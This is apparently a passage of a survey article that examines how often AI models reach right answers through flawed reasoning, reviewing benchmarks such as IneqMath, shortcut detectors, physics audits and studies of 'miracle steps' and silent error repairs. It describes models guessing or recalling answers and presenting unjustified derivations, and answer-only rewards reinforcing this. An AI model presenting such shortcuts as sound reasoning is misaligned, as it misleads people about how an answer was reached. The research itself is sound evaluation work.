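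Five prompted models grade each solution. One checks the final answer, and the other four each look for one flaw: drawing a general conclusion from a few numerical examples, leaving a logical gap, using rounded numbers where the argument needs exact ones, or miscalculating. Overall accuracy is the share of solutions that pass all five checks. Sheng and colleagues report each model's drop from answer accuracy to overall accuracy in percentage points. Dividing that drop by answer accuracy gives the false-positive rate in the last column below. The last three rows use results from the public IneqMath leaderboard, dated June to August 2025.

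| Model | Right answer | Right answer and no flaw found | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 92% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |
| o3-pro | 68.5% | 46.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 66.0% | 46.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 29% |

The first four rates in the table are far above the 51.8% for Omni-MATH, largely because of what the graders count as a flaw. Averaged over the 29 models in the original study, 85.0% of solutions had a logical gap and 59.7% generalised from examples, but only 6.8% contained a miscalculation. A model can often find the best constant by trying a few values, but the graders fail a solution that does this even if all its numbers are right. This standard is fair, since the prompt asked for rigorous and logically sound steps.

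The graders make mistakes. On solutions that people had also labelled, the four step graders agreed with the human labels in 91%, 96%, 96% and 71% of cases, and the calculation grader had the lowest agreement. A solution must pass all four checks, so each grader's false alarms increase the chance that a sound solution fails. If each grader independently failed 5% of sound solutions, about 19% of sound solutions would fail at least one check. That would inflate the rates somewhat, but it could not produce a rate of 90%.

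Sheng and colleagues concluded that larger models and longer reasoning brought only limited gains in overall accuracy. Within about two months, new leaderboard entries showed larger gains. Part of the improvement comes from longer token limits, since the original study stopped reasoning models at 10,000 tokens and the three later entries had 30,000 or 40,000. But o1 stayed at 8.0% even with 40,000, so the limit cannot explain all of the improvement.

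### Shortcuts to the right answer

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) measures a slightly different kind of solution, called a hack. A hack has the right answer, but at an essential step it uses a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Typical shortcuts are numerical search, trying candidates one by one, and guessing an answer or formula and checking that it fits.

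Under the definition, an unusual method may or may not be a hack, depending on whether it replaces the step the problem was designed to test, whether it avoids the intended skill rather than exercising it in another way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer. For example, two chemistry solutions both identify an unknown salt by trying candidate compounds. One first derives an equation from the data, then tries iron and uses the equation to exclude the alternatives. The other is a hack because it starts from thallium sulphate, recalled from memory, and uses the data only to confirm that guess, when the data should have singled out the salt. It checks that thallium sulphate is 81% metal by mass but never calculates the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).

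To calibrate an automatic detector, the team had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with one expert per solution. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2% of them. The team had deliberately included many solutions that an earlier detector had flagged, so this figure does not estimate how common shortcuts are. The final detector takes a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It has no access to the reference answer or to whether the solution's answer is right.

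The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, so they are not false-positive rates. The mix of models also exaggerates the rise, because only strong models answered the easy problems, while eleven models of very different strength answered the harder ones. Counting only the strongest current version in each model family gives 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

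The next table covers the competition and HLE problems together. Its middle column gives the share of correct answers that the detector flagged, the figure closest to a false-positive rate.

| Model | Right answers | Flagged share of right answers | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
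| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers, but Kimi-K3 has the most that are correct and unflagged. The flagged share of correct answers is much higher for the two weakest models but shows no clear trend among the other nine, which only partly supports Ren and colleagues' claim that it grows steeply as models get weaker. GPT-4.1's 44.1% is also based on only about 30 correct answers. Gemini's 8.2% is not quite comparable with the other figures, because a model never votes on its own solutions. Flagging a Gemini solution therefore takes both of the other two judges, while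 flagging one from Kimi-K3 takes any two of three.

Whether the count includes wrong answers makes a big difference. The detector flagged shortcuts in 38.2% of all solutions from Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.9% of those from its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Among right answers, the figures are 23.7% and 21.2%, so most of the extra shortcuts led to wrong answers.

### How far to trust the detector

Compared with the expert labels, the detector missed 39% of the shortcuts (40) and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions (32). Because the misses outnumber the false alarms, Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds.

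This doesn't follow, because the balance between misses and false alarms depends on how common shortcuts are. If a share s of solutions contain a shortcut, the detector flags:

0.61 × s + 0.17 × (1 − s)

The flagged share equals the true share, s, when s is about 30%. Above that the detector flags too few solutions, and below it too many. The share in the labelled sample was above 30% because of how the team selected it, but ten of the eleven models in the table have a flagged share below 30%. If the detector had the same error rates on these models as on the labelled sample, those ten figures would be too high. The rates can't be exactly the same, since false alarms on 17% of clean solutions would alone push the flagged share on easy problems far above the 2.2% observed.

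Ren and colleagues also improved their estimate for their three strongest models by reweighting the expert labels to match the natural mix of flagged and unflagged solutions. This raised the estimated share of shortcuts from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry, so the earlier detector probably undercounted shortcuts in those models' solutions overall. It is still unclear whether the final detector undercounts them among solutions with correct answers.

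### Forbidding shortcuts

If models can solve these problems properly but take shortcuts instead, telling them not to should produce more solutions that are sound. Ren and colleagues tested this with four prompts on three models. The strictest prompt told the model to name its method before starting and to mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four prompts let the model state that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

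With the strictest prompt, the flagged share of all solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of solutions that were both correct and unflagged also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the models mostly could not derive the answers they had been reaching by shortcut.

That seems right for many of the problems, but the prompt also suppressed good work. Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, 3.4 came from answers the detector would have passed. A milder prompt, which allowed systematic search where no analytic method exists, lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points and left the share of correct, unflagged answers roughly unchanged. The test is also somewhat circular because the team built the prompts and the detector from the same expert labels, so a model that follows the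 prompt may write up a shortcut in a form the detector passes.

### Whether a shortcut is an error

A search carried out correctly contains no false statement, so these figures might not measure flawed reasoning. For example, one of Ren and colleagues' problems asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes from the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack, partly because the model only verified that its candidates matched the given product. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer correct, and the solution has no flawed step if the arithmetic is right.

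Other examples count against the objection. One model, asked for a formula for a sequence, listed the first few terms, guessed a formula involving the golden ratio and checked that it fitted. A different formula could fit the same terms, so the conclusion is unjustified. Wang and colleagues' readers would probably have marked this inference as a logical error, and it would also fail IneqMath's check for generalising from examples.

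Ren and colleagues tested whether shortcuts and step errors overlap by running an ordinary step checker on 226 right-answer solutions. It flagged errors in 85.3% of the solutions with shortcuts and 53.0% of the clean ones. They conclude that shortcuts and step errors are different things, and put the checker's precision as a shortcut detector at about 42%, although the two percentages imply about 60% for this sample. Their conclusion holds with either figure, but the checker did flag most of the solutions with shortcuts. Some of those flags may be false alarms, as some of the flags on clean solutions surely are.

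The objection is partly right. The flagged shares include some valid solutions that would not be false positives under a step-by-step rule, and they leave out ordinary slips in solutions that used the intended method. They are useful for judging whether a model has the skill a test is meant to measure, but someone who only needs a justified answer has no reason to reject the six primes.

### Rates for newer models

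In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues audited, step by step, how GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 multi-step physics questions from HLE. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained an error, a false-positive rate of 15.6%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 22%.

Under their rule, a step is wrong if it makes a false claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the solution's own earlier reasoning, even if the model later drops or corrects it. A plausible claim without a proof does not count as an error. Most of the 24 errors did not affect the result, for example because they were in a side remark or a calculation whose exact value did not matter. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions, 1.3% of those with right answers.

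These labels are less reliable than those in ProcessBench. Physicists read 174 of the study's 237 solutions, and two language models assessed all 237 in a structured debate. The physicists and the models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The lead author settled the disagreements and set the final label for 16 of the 24 false positives.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, covered newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5. Their experts re-graded final answers but did not look for flawed steps in solutions that reached the right answer. The audit is still relevant to false-positive rates because it shows how often the answer check fails. On HLE physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues corrected the grading and dropped flawed questions, which left 116 of the original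 202 questions.

Errors in an answer key raise the measured false-positive rate in two ways. They exclude sound solutions from the group counted as correct, and they add solutions that match a wrong answer and so must contain a flaw. Yeadon and colleagues guarded against this by correcting the reference answers to 14 of their 79 questions.

Expert audits are slow, so some researchers have a language model check the reasoning instead. CoT-Pass@k is a version of pass@k (the same metric as pass@N) that counts a right answer only if a judge model also accepts the steps. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) compared the two metrics on competition problems, with 64 attempts per problem. On average, CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points lower than pass@k for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points lower for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models.

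The judges behind this apparent steep fall in false positives barely reacted to errors. When Taşaltı and colleagues changed one number in the middle of a solution and left the final answer correct, three judge models accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the newer models reason more soundly.

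### Difficulty, model strength and definition

The chances p and q from the pass@N example also give the false-positive rate for single attempts at a problem:

false-positive rate = q / (p + q)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer through a flawed step 2% of the time. If it also solves the problem soundly 60% of the time, about 3% of its right answers are false positives. That share rises to 25% if it solves the problem soundly only 6% of the time, and to 50% if it does so only 2% of the time. False positives are equally frequent in all three cases, but they make up a larger share of right answers when sound solutions are rarer.

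Harder problems and weaker models both reduce p, which can raise the false-positive rate, so a study has to hold one fixed to measure the effect of the other. The evidence is more consistent for difficulty than for model strength. In ProcessBench, every model had higher false-positive rates on harder problems, and Wang and colleagues found the same for Qwen2.5-Math-72B across their three problem sets.

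Model strength matters too, but mainly when the gap is large. GPT-5's implied rate on IneqMath is less than a third of GPT-4o's on the same problems. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, tested 28 reasoning models on 422 very easy questions and had another model judge the reasoning. Correct answers from the less accurate models contained flawed steps more often, and those from DeepSeek-R1 almost never did. Differences are harder to see between models of similar strength, as in ProcessBench and among the top nine in Ren and colleagues' table. Size is a poor guide to strength. On AIME, Wang and colleagues found a lower false-positive rate for a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters than for a general Llama model with 70 billion. The Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

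The form of the answer affects q. In IneqMath's relation problems, a random guess among the six options is right one time in six. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 42% of solutions to HLE mathematics problems but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark. They suggest that whole-number answers are easier to guess and check than formulas, but they treat this as a pattern, not an established cause.

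How an error is defined can change the rate as much as either of the other two factors, even when the solutions are the same. Yeadon and colleagues report a rate of 15.6% when any false statement counts and 1.3% when only errors that undermine the answer count, a twelve-fold difference. In IneqMath, the share of solutions with a logical gap is also about twelve times the share with a miscalculation. The rate in ProcessBench rises by only a slightly larger factor from primary-school to olympiad problems. The 51.8% for Omni-MATH in 2024 and the 15.6% for HLE physics in 2026 therefore do not show that reasoning has become three times as reliable, because Zheng and colleagues' readers could fail a solution for a missing justification and Yeadon and colleagues' could not.

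## How a flawed derivation still reaches the right answer

A grader who finds a mistake in a solution with the right answer has to decide whether the argument still supports the answer or the answer is right only by luck. These invented two-line solutions show six ways flawed working can lead to a right answer.

| Route | Problem | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error does not touch what was asked | What is the last digit of 23 × 47? | 23 × 47 = 1,181. (It is 1,081.) | The last digit is 1. |
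| A later step repairs the error | What is 15% of 80? | 15% of 80 is 15. | No, 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so it is 12. |
| Two errors cancel | What is the average of 4, 8, 12 and 16? | The sum is 30. (It is 40.) | 30 ÷ 3 = 10. (There are four numbers.) |
| An unproved assumption happens to hold | Three positive numbers add up to 12. What is their largest possible product? | By symmetry, the numbers must be equal. | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. |
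| A few cases become a general rule | What is the sum of the first 50 odd numbers? | 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². | So the sum is 50² = 2,500. |
| The answer appears without a derivation | What is the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7? | 2¹⁰⁰ is even and 7 is prime. | The remainder is therefore 2. |

The first three solutions contain false statements. The other three don't, but each lacks a reason for its answer.

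### Testing whether the answer survives

When a step is false, the grader can correct it, redo the lines that depend on it and see whether the answer changes. Replacing 1,181 with 1,081 leaves the last digit at 1, so the slip is harmless to anyone who needs only that digit. In the average of four numbers, correcting only the sum to 40 gives 40 ÷ 3, about 13.3, and correcting only the divisor gives 7.5, so the right answer depended on both mistakes. The bakery solution with the swapped fractions has the same defect, since correcting only the morning's fraction leaves 10 rolls instead of 15.

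When a derivation leaves out a reason, the grader has nothing to correct and must supply the reason, then judge how much of the problem's difficulty it contains. For the largest product of three positive numbers that add up to 12, a standard inequality fills the gap in one line. The average of the numbers is at least the cube root of their product, so the product is at most 4³. Symmetry alone doesn't prove that equal numbers give the maximum. If two non-negative numbers add up to 2, the largest sum of their squares is 4, from 2 and 0, while equal numbers give only 2.

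Extrapolating from a pattern is just as unreliable. Joining points on a circle with straight lines divides it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but 31, not 32, for six. The rule for odd numbers does hold in general, so whether to accept the solution depends on whether the problem was meant to test the proof. In the remainder problem, the missing reasoning is the entire solution. Since 2³ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, 2⁹⁹ does too, and 2¹⁰⁰ leaves 2.

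Severity also depends on what the solution is for. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of models rate each defect in a trace as neutral, minor, major or fatal. Their instructions reserve "fatal" for defects that would teach a false general rule to a model trained on the trace, such as a wrong formula, and list a one-step arithmetic mistake as major. A wrong formula in a side remark could therefore be fatal even if the answer doesn't depend on it, while an arithmetic slip that invalidates the argument could be only major. This scale makes sense for selecting training data, but a grader checking whether the trace supports the answer needs a different one.

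### Open and silent repairs

In the percentage example, the second line openly corrects the first. Models also correct errors without mentioning them. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, took sound solutions to word problems, changed a number in an essential calculation, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They checked by hand that carrying the changed number forward would give a wrong answer.

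In one of their examples, a ten-acre farm produces 5 tons of grapes per acre. The altered solution gives the yield as 7 tons, then multiplies 10 by 5 and reaches the right answer with no mention of the discrepancy. Correcting the 7 changes nothing after it, so the error passes the test for false statements, but a reader still has to deal with a false line. If the problem doesn't give the right number and the model has to calculate it, correcting the error without saying so looks much like giving an answer without a derivation.

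Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all recovered more often when the inserted error was large (101 added to a number instead of 1). For GPT-4, larger errors led to more open repairs and fewer silent ones. For the other two models, most of the increase was in silent repairs. The results show that both kinds of repair happen, but they can't be used to estimate current rates because the models are old and the errors were artificial.

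Newer reasoning models write long traces with many abandoned attempts. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which statements in a trace depend on which others. The traces came from three such models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B, working on competition mathematics and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Of the wrong steps, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% contributed to a right answer and 14.4% to a wrong one.

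Language models did the labelling, and the one that linked the statements made many mistakes. Its F1 score against links drawn by people was 0.646, where 1 is a perfect match and both missed and spurious links lower the score. A missed link can make an error look unused, so the true share of unused errors may be lower than 79.6%.

Lee and colleagues also looked at cases where a model explicitly revised a statement during its reasoning. The original statements were right 64% of the time and the revised ones 84%, so a grader can't treat a revision as proof that the earlier step was wrong.

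### Six categories from one small model

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified the flaws in solutions that reached the right answer. The solutions came from a four-billion-parameter model, which they had trained from Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Their sample contained four solutions to each of 170 problems from two American competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and two datasets, MATH and OlympiadBench.

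Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaws. Four doctoral students then read the solutions and assigned each false positive to a category on the list or to "other". The team discarded five problems. The final classification has six categories, shown here with examples from the paper.

| Category | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
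| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
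| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The counts add up to 131, but they are best read as rough proportions, because a solution can have several flaws and another table in the paper lists 152 flawed solutions among the model's 403 right answers.

The 15 cases of outcome irrelevance do not affect the answer. The 43 coincidences and miracle steps leave the answer unsupported. The other 73 flaws are steps given without justification, and the counts don't show how serious these gaps were. A missing check that x is not zero can often be filled in with one line, but a missing proof that a pattern holds for every n may be the whole problem.

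### Answering without any working

Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps occur because the model memorised some answers during pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. To investigate, they made it give a final answer with no working and collected 64 high-probability candidates for each problem. The right answer was among the candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. It was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other types of false positive.

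The model can therefore often produce the right answer without writing a derivation, at least once in many attempts. Blind guessing cannot explain this on AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999 and 64 different guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

The case for memorisation is weaker. A memorised answer should probably rank near the top, but this test counts a right answer anywhere among the 64 candidates. For one AIME problem with the answer 809, they included 807, 808 and 810, as well as 675 and 1,350. A rough calculation inside the network could produce such a list as easily as an imperfect memory.

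Mang and colleagues argue that the simplicity of the problems is not the main explanation, because the model solves fewer than 20% of competition problems in one attempt even when it writes out its working. This argument is weaker for the easier problems in their sample, such as many of those from MATH.

The gap between 83% and 63% is also uncertain. If the 83% comes from the 21 miracle steps that the annotators found, the true figure could be from about 62% to 94%. The problems in the two groups may differ in difficulty or how easy their answers are to guess. Mang and colleagues call the link with memorisation correlational. Repeating the test on problems written after the model was trained would be more informative, because the model could not have memorised those answers but could still calculate or guess them.

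The grader does not need to settle this. A solution that jumps to its answer fails to justify it, whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out internally. The cause matters more to developers, since a reward for right answers reinforces either shortcut. (Mang and colleagues report that a reward for the working reduced miracle steps by 71%.)

### Questions chosen to produce false positives

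Mang and colleagues then tested four leading models on 32 questions. They chose questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always by flawed reasoning. Each leading model wrote one solution per question, and people graded the solutions.

| Model | Right answers | With flawed reasoning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
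| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42.3% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% |

The selection favours questions that are hard to solve soundly but whose answers a model can reach by a flawed route, so these rates don't apply to ordinary mathematics problems. It probably raises the rate for other models too. The samples are also small, so the plausible ranges are wide, roughly 5% to 30% for GPT-5 and 30% to 65% for o4-mini. The annotators noted that o4-mini often left out steps, which made its reasoning hard to assess and may have raised its rate.

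Stronger models in the set can go wrong on the same question in different ways. One question asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The only pair is a = 1/2 and b = 1. Claude Sonnet 4 found it by trial, tried some other values without success and declared it the only one without proof. GPT-5 ignored the possibility of a zero denominator while simplifying, and o4-mini made a substitution error. Claude's omission is more serious than GPT-5's if the zero case is easy to rule out, because the main task is to prove that there are no other pairs. Mang and colleagues count the two omissions equally.

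### What the errors did in an audit of physics solutions

The physics audit by Yeadon and colleagues gives a much milder picture. They started with 144 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam that required an exact answer, so models could not succeed by picking an option. They then removed questions that did not need several steps of physical reasoning, which left 99. They used nine for a pilot and later dropped another 11 because of problems such as ambiguity.

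For each of the remaining 79 questions, the models had to present a solution in numbered steps, with one logical operation per step. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 were false positives, which had a right answer but at least one error. Yeadon and colleagues classified the errors in the false positives by their role in the solution.

| Role of the error | Count | Example |
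|---|---|---|
| Part of an exploratory attempt, or repaired later | 8 | Gives the rank of a matrix as 1, then several steps later calculates it correctly as d |
| Side claim | 7 | Misdescribes the phase of a wave when the question asks only for its amplitude |
| Slip that leaves the conclusion intact | 7 | Uses a wrong formula twice, and the extra factors multiply to 1 |
| Failure of the argument for the answer | 2 | Explains the direction of change for the wrong quantity |

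The wrong formula in the third row passes the test for false statements because correcting it removes both extra factors. In the average example, the two mistakes are independent, so correcting one leaves the other in place.

One of the two serious cases was a question about whether a particular resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model reasoned that an amplitude goes down and answered "down". The frequency also goes down, but the solution gave no reason for that. The other case was a question about how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly treated every non-zero value as occurring exactly twice. The two values it treated as equal are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still right because both are below 14.

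Two out of 24 is about 8%, but with so few errors the true share could be between about 2% and 26%. The labels are also uncertain. When the physicists and the language models both marked an error in a solution, they chose the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

In the pilot, six annotators also recorded the type of each error. 74.5% of their judgements fell into just two categories, and Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question about error type. They later sorted the 24 errors by role themselves, but did not report how well independent raters would agree on those roles. The eight exploratory or repaired errors are especially sensitive to the annotation rules, because annotators in the pilot disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning.

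### Why the two studies give such different impressions

One difference is the kind of text that people graded. Mang and colleagues' small model worked out the problem and presented the solution in the same text, so that text included its failed attempts. Yeadon and colleagues asked for a solution written for a reader, which can omit false starts from the model's private reasoning.

Private traces can contain many more errors. Wang, Singh and colleagues ran their panel on 1,920 reasoning traces from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on AIME 2026, averaging about 13,000 tokens each. The panel found a defect in 505 (33%) of the 1,536 traces with a right answer. Right-answer traces averaged 0.17 fatal defects, compared with 2.31 for wrong-answer traces. No human has checked the severity ratings, so the contrast between the two groups is more informative than either average alone. The type of text probably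 matters less for the 32-question set, where the leading models' responses were also finished solutions.

The two studies chose problems in ways that pushed their results in opposite directions. Mang and colleagues picked their 32 questions because flawed reasoning could reach the answers, while Yeadon and colleagues tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by guessing or recall.

The definitions of error differ almost as much. Many of the 73 missing reasons in Mang and colleagues' classification would not count as errors under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, which covers only false claims. Conversely, Mang and colleagues tell their automatic judge not to count errors that the model corrects itself, so some of the eight exploratory or repaired errors would not count under those instructions.

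Excluding both groups makes the definitions more alike, but the results still differ widely. Of the remaining flaws, 43 of 58 leave the answer unsupported in Mang and colleagues' classification, compared with 2 of 16 in the physics audit. The rest of the difference probably comes from the problems and the models. Mang and colleagues classified flaws from a small model that often could not solve competition problems soundly, while the physics solutions came from much stronger models.

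## Whether a wrong answer contains one bad step or several

The number of flawed steps behind a wrong answer matters for repairing the trace or learning from it. If a single mistake usually causes the failure, marking the whole trace as wrong penalises many correct steps. If wrong answers tend to involve several mistakes, fixing the first will often leave the answer wrong.

### Three ways to count

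"Only one bad step" can mean that the trace has one root error, that an annotator marked one step wrong, or that one correction is enough to reach the right answer. An invented problem shows how far these three meanings can differ. A hall has 12 rows of 15 seats. Members reserve a third of the seats, and the rest sell for £8 each. How much do the sales bring in? The right answer is £960.

| Step | Kind of error | After correcting only step 1 |
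|---|---|---|
| 1. The hall has 12 × 15 = 150 seats. | Root error | 12 × 15 = 180 |
| 2. Members reserve a third of 150, which is 50. | Inherited | A third of 180 is 60 |
| 3. That leaves 150 − 50 = 100 seats to sell. | Inherited | 180 − 60 = 120 |
| 4. There are three times as many seats on sale as reserved. | Root error (100 is twice 50) | Still false (120 is twice 60) |
| 5. The sales bring in 100 × £8 = £800. | Inherited | 120 × £8 = £960, right |

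The solution has two root errors, in steps 1 and 4. An annotator who counts inherited errors would mark all five steps wrong, and one who stops at the first error would mark only step 1. Correcting step 1 is enough to reach the right answer, because the answer doesn't depend on the false comparison in step 4.

If each root error has a step to itself and inherited errors count as wrong, the three numbers always come in the same order:

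corrections needed ≤ root errors ≤ wrong steps

Correcting every root error leaves a sound solution, so the number of corrections needed is never more than the number of root errors. Every root error is also a wrong step, so there are at least as many wrong steps as root errors. The share of wrong answers with "one bad step" is therefore highest if we count corrections and lowest if we count wrong steps.

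Annotators also need a rule for when an earlier error makes a later step wrong. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, a later step that uses the error to advance the argument counts as wrong and gets the original error's type, while a step that only restates the reasoning so far counts as correct. If a model falsely claims that a dog barks in the recording and then uses the bark to choose an answer, both steps get the label for claiming a sound that isn't there, so adding up the labels would count one mishearing as two errors.

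The number of corrections depends on what a correction is allowed to change. In the table, correcting step 1 changes only that step and the numbers that depend on it. A researcher could instead have the model rewrite the solution from the mistake onward, which gives it a new attempt at every later step.

*InT* (2026) describes a method for training models on their own corrections, and its instructions are more flexible still. The model looks for the first critical error, meaning a factual error or logical fallacy that disrupts the reasoning and that no later step corrects. It then proposes a replacement for one step, not necessarily the faulty one. The replacement can come before the error to avoid it, or after the error to recognise and repair it.

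### Wrong solutions from a 2022 model

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) sorted 50 randomly chosen wrong solutions to GSM8K problems by the changes needed to make all the reasoning correct, which comes close to counting root errors. The solutions came from LaMDA 137B, a Google model that solved only 14.3% of GSM8K problems.

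| Repair needed | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a calculator slip | 4 (8%) | Gives 3 × 25 × 8 as 300 instead of 600 |
| Change the numbers or symbols in the equations | 8 (16%) | Multiplies weekly hours by hourly pay instead of by weeks |
| Add one missing step | 11 (22%) | Finds that two recipes have 20 and 40 instructions, but doesn't add them |
| Rewrite substantially | 27 (54%) | Misunderstands what the total refers to |

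Wei and colleagues describe the first three groups, 46% of the sample, as almost correct, but some of these 23 solutions had more than one error. Of all 50 solutions, 17 had a calculator slip on top of some other error, and Wei and colleagues ignored these extra slips when sorting. If all 17 were among the 19 solutions with wrong symbols or a missing step, only 6 of the 50 (12%) needed a single small repair. If the extra slips were spread evenly over all the solutions with other errors, about 16 (32%) did.

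The paper's example of a symbol error contains one of these extra slips. Jill teaches 35 hours a week at $20 an hour and coaches 15 hours a week at $30 an hour, for 50 weeks a year. The model multiplied 15 by 30 instead of 50, which gave 450 hours of coaching rather than 750. It then calculated 20 × 1,750 + 30 × 450 as 36,500 instead of 48,500. Reaching the right answer, $57,500, requires correcting both the coaching hours and the final sum.

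A solution that needs a substantial rewrite can also have just one root error. In another example, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver ones. The model subtracted 30 from 110 to get 80 silver coins, which left 30 gold. The correct answer is 70 gold and 40 silver. Wei and colleagues say that solutions in this group had multiple mistakes, but here a single misreading accounts for both wrong numbers. The 46% is therefore an upper limit on the share of sampled solutions that needed one small repair, but the share with one root error could be higher.

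Running every equation through a calculator raised LaMDA's accuracy on the full test from 14.3% to 17.8%, so arithmetic errors alone accounted for about 4% of its wrong answers. The rate in the sample was 8%, but that is only four cases out of 50, too few to rule out a true rate of 4%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models solve nearly all GSM8K problems and make different mistakes. Calculator errors appeared in 21 of the 50 LaMDA solutions. In DeltaBench, He and colleagues' collection of long traces, calculation errors make up only 3.1% of the errors annotators found in DeepSeek-R1's work. The first figure is a share of solutions and the second a share of errors, but the difference is large enough to suggest a real change.

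### Restarting from the first mistake

Tyen and colleagues tested whether a model could reach the right answer once someone else had located its first mistake. They gave PaLM 2 its own traces from BIG-Bench Mistake. They cut each flawed trace just before the first marked mistake and had the model write that step again, with more randomness than before, generating up to eight versions to find one that differed from the original. The model then continued from that version to a new answer, without being told what had gone wrong. They left traces with no marked mistake unchanged.

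For comparison, the team also restarted traces from randomly chosen steps. The next table gives the results for both.

| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers made right: first mistake | Wrong answers made right: random step | Right answers made wrong: first mistake | Right answers made wrong: random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
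| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Bracket matching | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Across all five tasks, restarting from the first mistake fixed about 26% of the wrong answers, compared with 12% when restarting from a random step. One well-placed correction can therefore be enough, although part of the gain comes from having a second attempt.

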